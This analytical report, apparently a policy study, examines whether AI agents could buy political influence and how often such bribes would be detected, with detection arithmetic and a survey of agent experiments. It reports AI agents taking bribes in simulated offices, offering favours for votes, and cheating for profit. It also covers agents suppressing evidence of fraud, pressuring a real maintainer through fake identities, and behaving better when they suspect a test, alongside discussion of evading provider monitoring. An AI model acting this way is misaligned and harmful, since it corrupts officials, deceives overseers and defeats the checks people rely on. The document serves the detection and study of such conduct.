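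A model can also only learn from corruption that someone has found. Brazil's lottery limits this problem because the government chose the towns to audit at random. MARA, another Brazilian project, instead scores individual civil servants using past convictions. Critics say it concentrates on agencies with good internal controls, because those are the agencies that catch people. *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025) describes software that reads Brazilian audit reports and reproduces 71 to 73 per cent of the variation in experts' ratings where the experts agree most, but the software can only count irregularities that the auditors wrote down.

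There are no confirmed cases of AI systems buying political influence to learn from. Even the first convictions may provide outdated examples, because, as Barabesi and colleagues point out, final court judgments can take so long that the rules learned from them are already out of date. Searching for unusual payments avoids the need for past cases, but it requires a stable idea of what is usual, and that will change as more companies let AI agents make their payments.

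### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a government signs 10,000 contracts a year and 1 per cent of them are corrupt. A screening tool catches 80 per cent of the corrupt contracts and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 80 of the 100 corrupt contracts, along with 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

80 / (80 + 495) = 13.9 per cent

About six in seven flags are therefore false. The tool is rarely wrong about any one contract, but honest contracts so outnumber corrupt ones that even a low error rate produces mostly false flags. The Italian and Brazilian models did much better partly because they looked for something more common.

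| | How common corruption is | Corrupt cases caught | Honest cases wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Italian towns, 2012 | 9% | 74% | 14% | 35% |
| Brazilian towns | 42% | 56% | 16% | 72% |

If the Brazilian model kept the same error rates but only 1 per cent of towns were corrupt, just 3 per cent of the towns it flagged would be corrupt.

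Whether 14 per cent is good enough depends on how long it takes to check a flag. If each one takes an investigator two days, the 575 flags will take 1,150 days, or about 14 days for every corrupt contract found. That would occupy about five investigators for a year. Checking contracts at random would take 200 days for every corrupt one found, so the tool is very useful if the agency has five investigators. If it has only one, about four fifths of the flags will go unchecked.

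Investigators can save time by pursuing only contracts that also fail a second test. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. Only 64 corrupt and about 25 honest contracts would fail both, so 72 per cent of the contracts still flagged would be corrupt. But 36 of the 100 corrupt contracts would escape, up from 20 with one test. Two tests that use the same tender data will probably make the same mistakes. Their mistakes would be closer to unrelated if one test looked for suspicious tenders and the other for unexplained money in officials' bank accounts.

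The same arithmetic is a reason not to build a tool that looks only for bribes paid by AI agents. If one contract in 10,000 involved such a bribe and the tool had the error rates above, only about one flag in 600 would be correct. A tool that looks for corrupt decisions in general would also find some of the AI agents' bribes, and its flags would be correct far more often.

### Screening systems in use

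In Brazil, a system called Alice reads federal tender notices every day and emails auditors about possible problems before the government awards the contracts. According to U4's review, it helped suspend or cancel tenders worth R$9.7 billion (about $1.75 billion) between 2019 and 2022. That total may include tenders cancelled over honest mistakes as well as corruption. Alice's early alerts let officials stop a bad contract before any public money is spent, which an ordinary audit can't do. But there weren't enough staff to follow up, and auditors complained that they received more alerts than they could check, so some probably went unread.

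Transparency International's Ukrainian branch built DOZORRO, a system whose software learned from 20 experts' judgments of about 3,500 tenders. The experts didn't see the amounts or the buyers' names. The system doesn't use a fixed list of red flags, because officials could learn to avoid one. In July 2025 the DOZORRO team examined 165 procurement procedures and found violations in 89 tenders, most often inflated prices. Its work prevented about €2.7 million of wasteful spending in the first half of that year, a small sum next to the €207 million at stake in the July procedures alone, though the team can only ask public bodies to change a tender or refer the case to the police.

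U4's *Artificial intelligence in anti-corruption* reports that several other early tools closed or failed to spread, for reasons including lack of money, poor data, fading public interest and weak links to the agencies that were supposed to act on the results. Rosie, for example, posted its findings on social media, but fewer people responded than its creators had hoped. The review adds that no such technology will work if the people in charge of it profit from corruption. Officials could also sell information about what the software looks for.

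### Investigators with AI

Investigators can also use AI to search for automated bribes, and they have powers that no payer has. There is some evidence that such tools help. Brazil's tax authority uses a system called ContÁgil that reportedly does in an hour what takes a human inspector a week. Investigators used it in Operation Car Wash, Brazil's largest corruption inquiry, to connect politicians with shell companies. In Peru, software that reads suspicious transaction reports doubled the rate at which investigators could refer cases to prosecutors.

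If AI cut the work of checking each of the 575 flags in the example from two days to two hours, investigators could check them all in about 144 working days, or less than two days per corrupt contract. This would help much more than a tool that produced additional flags. Most of the systems in U4's reviews predate the AI agents of 2026, so their results may understate what investigators could achieve now.

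There are two reasons to doubt this would cancel out the payer's advantage. The first is that agencies adopt such tools slowly. In an OECD survey of 59 anti-corruption and audit bodies, described by U4, few had advanced projects that used language models, and the most common worry was a shortage of skilled staff. The OECD advises agencies to begin with low-risk tasks, leave sensitive decisions to people and document how they obtained any AI-generated evidence, none of which a payer has to do.

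Prosecutors need to be careful with software because its mistakes could lose them convictions, while a payer whose software makes a mistake may lose one bribe. Britain's Serious Fraud Office used software to search 30 million documents in its investigation of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and said this cost 80 per cent less than hiring outside lawyers. But by 2024 lawyers were asking whether faults in its old and current software had kept evidence from defendants in earlier cases. In February 2025 the office noticed that searches with its current software were leaving out some documents because of their format.

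The second reason is that AI mostly speeds up the reading of records that investigators already have. The kiosk agent's messages are on the company's computers, and the chair's bank statements are at a bank. Investigators usually need grounds for suspicion before they can demand either, and faster reading doesn't give them those grounds. Once they have the records, AI would help a great deal, for example by reading years of an agent's logs.

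Records of lawful influence are often public, so outsiders can screen them without permission. Transparency International UK has used language models to sort more than 140,000 records of lobbying meetings by subject. Matching such records with donations and council votes would once have taken a team of researchers months. A local newspaper could now try it for one city, and might notice that the kiosk company's lobbyist had met every member of the committee before the vote.

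## Tests of AI agents that handle money

The methods described so far matter only if AI agents would pay for influence. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, by giving an agent a budget, a goal and an official who might take a bribe. None of the experiments below let an agent donate to a politician, either. Interest groups in *PoliticalSim* can offer campaign money for votes, but the simulation gives them that option, so it can't show whether an agent told to raise profit would think of it.

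*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) uses a story much like the kiosk case. A person whose savings are running out needs a permit to open a small shop, and an official privately suggests that a payment would speed things up. But the models only judge the situation and have no money to spend, so evidence of what agents do has to come from experiments in which they held office, traded favours or ran businesses.

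### Models in government office

In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had AI agents play government institutions, such as the treasury, the parliament and the courts. Each agent had its own goals and powers. The researchers tried three invented systems: a "communist" one with power concentrated at the top, a "socialist" one with an elected parliament and a mixed economy, and a "federal" one modelled on the United States.

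A separate AI model then read the transcripts in 28,112 segments and scored them for 14 kinds of misconduct. A simulation run counted as corrupt if at least one segment clearly showed bribery, theft, fraud, favouritism or one of four similar abuses. The table gives the share of corrupt runs, with the share of severe cases in brackets.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
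| GPT-5 mini | 75% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 42% (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% (10%) | 0% (0%) | 60% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70% (60%) | 50% (30%) | 60% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90% (70%) | 80% (80%) | 70% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% (80%) | 80% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government matters more than the choice of model, except for models that are corrupt almost everywhere. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5 mini did worst in the communist system and Claude did worst in the federal one. Each percentage also comes from only eight to twelve runs, so even Claude's result of zero out of ten in the socialist system is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31 per cent.

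The AI judge is another weakness. When people rated 200 of the segments, they agreed with 82 per cent of the judge's flags, and the judge caught 74 per cent of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are, if anything, slightly too low. This may be true of segments, but a single flag makes a whole run count as corrupt, and an average run probably had about 150 segments. If the judge wrongly flagged one clean segment in 200, about half of all clean runs would count as corrupt (1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰ = 53 per cent). Claude's rate of zero suggests that the judge did better than that, at least for some transcripts.

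More importantly, these agents held office, whereas the kiosk agent would bribe an official from outside. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an AI official might abuse its power than of whether an AI buyer would approach a human official. The published rates also don't separate bribery from favouritism or fraud. The simple safeguards tested, including a charter of four short rules that began with "No bribes", helped in some settings but didn't reliably prevent severe cases.

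### Favours for votes

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to vote-buying. In its game, five AI agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, so an agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. One agent is the manager and can punish or reward the others. The agents elect a manager every five rounds, and candidates can send voters private messages before the vote.

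When the manager's job was unpaid, only two of the six models offered private deals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 20 offers per 100 agent turns and Qwen Plus made 12. When the job paid five tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26, and models from Google, DeepSeek and xAI also began making offers, but GPT-4o still made none.

This is the best available evidence that AI agents will offer favours for votes without being told to, and a modest prize was enough to prompt several of them to do so. But the game openly allowed such deals and no law prohibited them, so a candidate who promised to reward supporters was closer to an ordinary politician than to a briber.

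A corrupt deal also needs a willing partner. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six AI agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies trade with each other to inflate their results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part when it ran the other company. An official could likewise refuse the kiosk agent, and could also report it.

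Whether an agent agrees to something improper may depend on how it is worded. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents secret tools that would give them an unfair advantage over competitors. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged the unfairness but accepted anyway, citing the strategic benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused on grounds of fairness, but when the researchers described one of the offers in neutral words, it accepted every time. People seldom describe a bribe as one, and the foreign bribes that Cheung and colleagues could trace appeared in the accounts as fees or commissions. An agent that would refuse to "bribe the chair" might therefore pay $20,000 to a permit consultant whom the chair had recommended, possibly without recognising the payment as a bribe.

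### Orders and targets

The kiosk owner may never have to mention bribery. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people give instructions when cheating pays. Participants rolled a die in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting a higher number than they rolled. Some reported the results themselves, and others had a machine do it.

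| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

People cheated more when they could be less precise about what they wanted. Köbis and colleagues argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to ask for one. "Raise profit" is that kind of instruction. But the 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as cheating. Some participants may have seen "profit" as a normal business goal.

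In another experiment, people wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans, but the machines obeyed far more often. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. In the working-paper version, Köbis and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 complied with 79 per cent of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98 per cent. The most effective remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instructions.

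Those models are old by late-2026 standards, and lying about a die roll for a few cents is not a crime. The results on human refusals may hold up longer than those on the models. An owner who uses a compliant AI agent to arrange a bribe avoids the risk that an employee will refuse and become a possible witness.

Somewhat newer models reliably refuse some improper orders, but they sometimes break the same rule on their own. Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models through 828 simulated business decisions, such as making investments and setting wages, and judged them mostly on what they did rather than what they wrote. The models broke the rules in 8.5 to 40.6 per cent of their actions.

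In some cases the user asked the agent to break a rule, in others a manager or client pressed it to, and in the rest it had only a performance target. Six of the eight models broke rules more often when the user asked them to, but even with only a target, the models broke rules in 10 to 30 per cent of their actions. In a test with a limit on risky investments, all eight models obeyed the limit when the user told them to exceed it, but two exceeded the limit in more than 90 per cent of their actions when they had only a target for returns.

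If bribery works the same way, "raise profit" could be a more dangerous instruction than "bribe the chair", because the model wouldn't refuse it. Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with rising targets, and some that followed the rules at first later broke them. The kiosk agent would face similar pressure if its permits kept taking four months while its owner expected higher profits each quarter. Still, an agent can exceed an investment limit by entering one wrong number, and none of the 828 cases involved the plan and the partner needed to bribe an official.

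AI agents show the same tendency when they run simulated companies. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who tested 20 commercial models in this role with Andon Labs, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the misconduct "was deliberately done by agents to maximize profitability". *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models assisted fraud.

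Misconduct doesn't necessarily earn an AI agent more money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs of a vending-machine competition, while the winner, GPT-5.6 Sol, refunded $655. In one run, Opus 5 wrote in its reasoning that leaving refund emails unanswered would save money, since nothing clearly punished it.

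That reasoning makes it harder to interpret the good results in *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 never incurred a fine, while the weaker MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. The stronger models may have complied out of respect for the rules, or only because the fines made violations unprofitable. A model with the first motive would refuse to bribe the chair, but one with the second might offer the bribe after looking up the detection rates in the bribery studies.

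### An offer to the agent's boss

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested AI agents as targets of influence. Nine models each assisted an auditor called Jordan Lee. Each model estimated a figure in a client's accounts, then received a message disputing the estimate without evidence. In some versions, the client's finance chief added that the company would soon be recruiting and that Lee would have a good chance of a job if the audit went well.

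This hint backfired, with the models referring the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the finance chief added an irrelevant remark about moving offices. When the hint came from Lee's own boss and concerned a promotion, the three GPT-6 models escalated 72 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never escalated, but they also rarely changed their estimates.

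Recognising somebody else's improper offer is different from declining to make one, but the result matters for detection because officials may increasingly let AI assistants read their email. An assistant might read an AI buyer's message to the committee's chair before the chair did, and could alert the city's ethics officer if it had permission. It would probably recognise a blunt offer more easily than one hinted at in a polite invitation to lunch.

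### Pressure on a real person

All these experiments were simulations or had tiny stakes, but in July 2026 some agents acted against real people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine test of hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

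The most serious case involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. Like the committee's chair, the maintainer could grant or refuse an approval that the agent wanted. The agent used deception and social pressure instead of money, and nobody had told it to target the maintainer.

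In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When its researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. This is a good reason not to rely on models' answers about stories like the one with the shop permit to predict their behavior.

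Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test. They may have better judgment, or they may behave better when they suspect they are being watched. The same doubt applies to every experiment in this field. Tests may also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. An OpenAI spokesperson told Scientific American that AISI's tests took place under "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use".

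So some AI agents would plausibly pay for influence, particularly if they had a demanding target to meet and the payment looked like an ordinary fee. We can't estimate from these experiments how often they would do so.

### What agents can already pay for

By late 2026, consumer agents that shop through a user's own accounts are ordinary products, and many are set up to ask before they spend. Willison (2025) describes an early version of Anthropic's browser agent that asked the user to confirm each purchase by default, but also had an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. If the user has to confirm every payment, the agent can't bribe anyone without showing a human the recipient's name, though the user might click "yes" without reading it.

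Other agents have more freedom. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and can act on its own initiative, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Businesses can also give an agent their bank details, as Andon Labs has done with its shops. Such agents still make odd mistakes. In 2025, the agent running a small shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend* told customers for a time to send their payments to an account it had made up. An AI system buying influence could make a similar mistake and send a bribe to a stranger, who might well report it.

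An agent can also hold cryptocurrency in a wallet of its own, because whoever has the wallet's key controls the money and no bank has to approve the owner. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that some companies already sell computing power and access to AI models for cryptocurrency. An agent could therefore keep itself running without a human sponsor as long as

expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

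The hard part for an agent is earning enough money. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, it would need almost two years to save $20,000 for the chair, ignoring its costs. They also cite a test in which even a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures probably understate what they can earn now. But an agent with access to a company's bank account still has a large advantage over one that must earn its own money.

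AI agents can also hire people through the website RentAHuman, where they post jobs that need a human body, such as tasting food or attending a meeting. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes an agent that advertised in February 2026 for someone to meet its user outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Some users call the site a scam, and it is unclear how much real work goes through it, but older freelance platforms could serve the same purpose. A person who delivers an envelope for an AI buying influence may not know that it contains a bribe, but could still tell investigators when, where and to whom they delivered it.

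### Records that a human briber never makes

Unlike a human fixer, an AI agent works from text, and the software that runs it usually stores much of that text. The most important records are the principal's instructions, the reasoning that many models write out before acting, and a log of everything the agent did with its tools, including each email and payment.

For the kiosk company, these records could answer the question that bank statements leave open. The instructions would show whether the owner asked for a bribe or only for more profit. The reasoning might explain why the agent chose this consultant three weeks before the vote, as Opus 5's reasoning explained the missing refunds. The tool log would link the instructions and reasoning to the $20,000 transfer.

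Investigators should give more weight to the log of what an agent did than to the agent's own summary. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported that they had deleted confidential information, but the information was still accessible. An agent's written reasoning can also be incomplete or misleading, so investigators should use it to look for further evidence rather than treat it as proof.

The kiosk company controls its own copy of the records and could delete them. The provider, which runs the model on its servers and sells access to it, may have a second copy. It receives the agent's instructions and produces the agent's replies, so it can scan both with software for signs of crime before any money moves. Human bribery has no real equivalent of the provider. A bank sees a payment to a consultant, but the provider may also see the messages in which the agent and the consultant discussed the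 chair's vote.

However, a provider would have to pick out that conversation from a huge number of innocent ones, and most of its flags could be false, as in any search for a rare crime. It would also need to have monitoring in place. AISI's staff discovered their agents' behaviour through data transfers, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Outside testers have also found gaps in how a leading developer monitors its own agents.

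An AI agent may run without a provider, because developers of open-weight models publish the files and anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately. An agent program on a private computer may still send its requests to a provider's model, in which case the provider has a record. Wang ran three open-weight models on a single gaming graphics card. When the auditor's boss asked for a lower estimate without giving evidence, two of them complied in almost every trial (38 of 38 and 43 of 48). The six commercial models complied with such requests from a boss or a colleague in 10 of 538 trials.

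Three models in one experiment are too few to establish a rule, and the third open-weight model mostly refused. But a principal who wants an agent that follows corrupt instructions and leaves no record with an AI provider may be able to get one by downloading a free model. Investigators would then depend on the company's own computer and on records held by others, such as the bank, the email service and the recipient.

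### What one discovery can expose

Investigators can put an AI agent back in the same situation, which they can't do with a human fixer, provided the model is still available and they have its instructions. AISI did this when it replayed the attack on the software project. In the kiosk case, investigators could run the agent a hundred times with the owner's original instructions. If it offered a bribe in 60 of those runs, the owner's claim that nobody had ordered one would be more believable. If it offered one only after someone added a sentence about "looking after" the chair, that sentence would be the most important evidence in the case.

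Copies of one model can also behave very similarly. In Wang's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 escalated all 94 cases in which the client hinted at a job and none of the 94 in which the boss hinted at a promotion. If a model paid officials' friends as consistently, it would probably do so at many companies, and a provider that learned of one case could search its records for others. AISI did a similar search on a small scale. After noticing the first signs of trouble, it reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*).

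To illustrate how much this could matter, using invented numbers, suppose several companies use the same agent, each copy pays one bribe, and each bribe has an independent 2 per cent chance of being discovered by ordinary means. Suppose also that once one bribe is discovered, the provider searches its logs and finds 60 per cent of the others.

| Companies whose agent pays a bribe | Chance that any particular bribe is found |
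|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 500 | 61% |

Someone is almost certain to discover at least one of 500 bribes, so finding the others depends almost entirely on the search that follows. A buyer who uses a single agent, or whose model runs on a private machine, would not be exposed in this way by other people's mistakes.

The calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, investigators must realise that an AI agent made the payment; otherwise they will charge the company and never contact the provider. Second, copies of a model don't always behave alike. Claude Sonnet 5.5 escalated the client's job hint in 37 per cent of trials, so one copy's behaviour would have been a poor guide to another's. Companies also give their agents different instructions, and even a change of wording can reverse a model's answer.

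Similarity between models can also weaken a company's own controls. If the kiosk company uses a second copy of the agent's model to approve its payments, that copy may accept the consultant's invoice as readily as the agent did. In Seyedin and colleagues' game, groups whose members all ran the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, while mixed groups replaced theirs 8.3 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about invoices, but in *CoffeeBench* the model that refused the circular trades also came from a different developer. A company that uses software to check its agent's payments would probably do better with another developer's model.

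## An estimate of the chance of detection, route by route

This section estimates how often anyone would find out if AI agents paid for political influence. The estimate is an original calculation, not a published finding. It starts with bribes, where the evidence is best, and uses rougher methods for donations and lobbying. Several inputs are guesses, each explained so that readers can substitute their own.

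Karpoff and colleagues estimated that American authorities had caught 6.4 per cent of foreign bribers. That figure, which is roughly a rate per scheme, is the starting point here. The rate rose to 7.5 per cent when they treated a false accusation as twice as bad as a missed briber. It ranged from 6.1 to 10.7 per cent when they repeated the estimate year by year, using only the cases known at the time. Their lowest figure, 1.9 per cent, came from a rule so loose that it classed 82 per cent of companies as bribers.

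The calculation uses a low value of 1.9 per cent, a middle value of 6.4 per cent and a high value of 12 per cent. The high value would be right if half the companies that looked like bribers, but weren't confirmed as such, were innocent. A bribery rate of 82 per cent among companies is hard to believe, but a low detection rate suits the kiosk agent's single payment because American authorities concentrate on bribery that goes on for years.

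A low rate may also fit the present better than the past. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attorney general told prosecutors on 5 February 2025 to put cases linked to drug cartels first, and five days later President Trump paused foreign bribery enforcement. The University of Strathclyde's *What happens when corruption becomes profitable?* describes research on the pause, led by Lorenzo Crippa, which suggests that corruption becomes more attractive when governments stop enforcing the law.

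### Taking away self-reports

Companies that report themselves account for 31 of the 71 percentage points of OECD cases with a known source. If an AI buyer removed that source entirely and changed nothing else, the rate would fall to

6.4 × (71 − 31) / 71 = 3.6 per cent

A later count, in OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017), has a similar result. It counts each scheme once, however many people were punished for it. Self-reports exposed 59 of its 263 schemes, but the source is unknown for 55 per cent of all the schemes, so the result depends on how those were exposed.

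| OECD count | Assumption about unknown cases | Share lost with self-reports | Rate that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, per person or company | Same mix as the known cases | 44% | 3.6% |
| 2014, per person or company | None was a self-report | 31% | 4.4% |
| 2017, per scheme | Same mix as the known cases | 50% | 3.2% |
| 2017, per scheme | None was a self-report | 22% | 5.0% |

This adjustment is crude. It applies percentages from one set of cases to a rate from another. Karpoff and colleagues studied listed companies that faced American authorities, while the OECD counted individuals and companies of all kinds in many countries. The adjustment also assumes that nobody else would have exposed the bribes that companies reported. The OECD warns that the source of a case can be hard to identify, because a press report in one country may lead its police to ask a second country for help,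 which alerts the authorities there.

Removing every self-report probably makes the estimate too low as well, because a company's auditors could still find the payment. If an AI buyer prevented only whistleblower reports, which started about a tenth of the cases with a known source, the detection rate would be 5.8 per cent. Other software in the company might even report the payment in place of whistleblowers, because, as Wang notes, some AI agents report staged misconduct. How often they do so varies widely between model families.

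The chance of punishment would fall more than the chance of detection. In an OECD sample of 65 concluded cases, self-reported cases led to sanctions more often than those that began with media reports or whistleblowers.

### What an AI buyer adds

An AI buyer also creates risks that a human briber doesn't face. There are no data on how often these would expose a bribe, so the figures below are guesses.

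Logs can lead to a case only if an outsider reads them. Suppose that happens at 5 per cent of companies, because of a sale, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy, and one reader in ten notices the bribe. That would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of detection. If independent auditors read the logs of a quarter of companies and noticed one bribe in five, they would add 5 points. The low estimate is zero, because the agent or its owner may delete the evidence. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) describes a test in which most of the leading AI agents chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits.

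The provider that runs the model could notice the bribe while the agent is arranging it. The middle estimate for this route is a 1 per cent chance of detection. It is based on the assumptions that 80 per cent of AI buyers use a provider's model, that the provider's software flags 5 per cent of their bribes, and that staff report a quarter of those flags to the authorities. A provider that searched seriously for bribery might flag half of the bribes and report half of those flags. If 90 per cent of buyers used such providers, the chance would be 22.5 per cent. If the buyer runs the model on a private computer, the chance of detection by this route is zero.

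The people the agent approaches may report it. The detection rate for human bribers already includes this risk, so this estimate adds only the extra risk of dealing with a stranger. If half of AI buyers first approach someone who refuses, and one refuser in 50 reports the offer, the extra risk is 1 per cent. If rewards persuaded one in ten refusers and one in ten recipients or intermediaries to report, the extra risk would be about 15 per cent. It would be zero if the agent worked through a friend of the official, as a human fixer would.

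Finally, the discovery of one bribe may expose bribes paid by other copies of the same agent. In the earlier example of 20 companies whose agents all paid bribes, this added almost 20 percentage points to each company's risk of detection, so the high value is 20 per cent. The middle value, 0.5 per cent, assumes that one AI buyer in 40 belongs to such a group.

### Which assumption matters most

A bribe escapes only if it escapes in every one of these ways. If they are independent, the middle values give

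1 − (0.964 × 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995) = 6.5 per cent

The last column of the table gives the result when one assumption moves from its low to its high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human detection rate | 1.9% | 6.4% | 12% | 4.0–9.5% |
| Share lost with self-reports | 50% | 44% | 10% | 6.1–8.6% |
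| Outsiders read the logs | 0% | 0.5% | 5% | 6.0–11% |
| The provider reports the bribe | 0% | 1% | 22.5% | 5.5–27% |
| Someone the agent approached reports it | 0% | 1% | 15% | 5.5–20% |
| Another copy's bribe exposes this one | 0% | 0.5% | 20% | 6.0–25% |

The chance of detection is about 1 per cent with every assumption at its low value and about 55 per cent with every assumption at its high value. The middle result almost equals the human rate by coincidence. Doubling the four guesses about AI would raise the middle result to 9.3 per cent.

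The estimate is most sensitive to the assumption about provider monitoring. Changing that assumption can raise the estimate a lot but barely lower it, because the middle value already assumes that providers catch very little. Lowering the assumed human detection rate reduces the estimate most. For the kiosk agent's single bribe, the low human rate is more suitable and gives an estimate of about 4 per cent, roughly three quarters of which comes from the guesses about AI.

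### Ten schemes instead of one

A company could run the same agent in ten cities. If each scheme had an independent 3.6 per cent chance of detection, the chance of at least one being detected would be 31 per cent (1 − 0.964¹⁰). If the chance per scheme were 6.4 per cent, it would be 48 per cent.

If 3.6 per cent were the chance of detection per year instead of per scheme, a five-year scheme would have a 17 per cent chance of being detected, and the chance of detecting at least one of ten such schemes would be 84 per cent.

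Schemes run by one agent are unlikely to be independent, and the connection between them can help either side.

| How the ten schemes are connected | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 31% | 0.36 |
| The same flaw exposes all ten or none | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| After the first discovery, a search finds 60% of the others | 31% | 2.0 |

An agent that runs all its schemes the same way will therefore usually escape detection completely, but occasionally have them all discovered at once. If investigators realise that the first bribe came from an AI agent, the search in the last row finds more than five times as many schemes.

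### Donations and declared spending

We have no figure like the 6.4 per cent for hidden donations, so the best guide is the number of people who know. If each of the kiosk agent's twenty straw donors had a 0.5 per cent chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one would talk is about 10 per cent. At 5 per cent each, it is 64 per cent. A single gift through an organisation that doesn't name its donors may need only two people to know. If each had a 0.5 to 2 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk is 1 to 4 per cent.

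An AI agent could recruit strangers as donors more cheaply than a human fixer could, but strangers have less reason to keep quiet.

With declared spending, the payment itself is usually easy to find. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) looked up 836 companies in the US Senate's lobbying records and found reports from 651 of them between 2008 and 2025. It infers that the other 185 spent no more than the reporting thresholds, which follows only if all of them obeyed the law.

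The thresholds also measure money, which used to be a reasonable sign of how much lobbying a company did. An AI agent can write to every member of a legislature, follow up on each reply and draft amendments for a small fraction of what human lobbyists would cost. As this work gets cheaper, more lobbying could fall below the thresholds even if nobody is trying to hide it.

### Finding the payment and finding the AI

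A detected bribe may still look like an ordinary bribe by a company. In the middle estimate, about 2 of the 6.5 percentage points come from logs, providers and linked copies, which reveal the AI agent along with the payment. For the other 4.5 points, investigators would have to ask who chose the recipient and find records that show this. If they succeed in 40 per cent of those cases, the chance of both finding the bribe and learning that an AI agent arranged it is about 4 per cent. With a success rate of 10 per cent it would be 2.5 per cent, and with a success rate of 80 per cent it would be 5.6 per cent.

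Finding an AI agent doesn't always reveal its principal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a user who instructs a team of agents, which hire people for separate jobs. A person hired to deliver an envelope may lead investigators to an agent but not to the user behind it. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru point out that agents working together can also shift blame and split up their records, so that no single action reveals what happened. Investigators would need the whole team's logs.

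| Route | Chance of noticing the payment | Chance of also learning that an AI chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Bribe | About 6% (1–55%) | About 4% |
| Donation through twenty straw donors | 10–64% | Much lower, unless a donor leads to the agent's logs |
| Donation through an organisation | 1–4% | Probably under 2% |
| Declared spending | Nearly certain above the threshold, if the company files | Close to zero |

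Even a successful investigation usually comes too late to undo the influence. Almost half of the OECD's foreign bribery cases took between five and ten years from the last criminal act to the sanction, and the slowest took fifteen. The kiosk agent needs the chair's vote this spring. A single permit worth $400,000 a year would bring in $2.8 million over seven years. At a 4 per cent chance of detection, the fine would have to be about $70 million to make a $20,000 bribe unprofitable on average, which is more than a company with forty kiosks could pay.

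Catching the bribe after one year instead of seven would hardly reduce the necessary fine, because most of the expected profit comes from the 96 per cent of cases that nobody catches. It would still help the city, which could change the rule back six years earlier.

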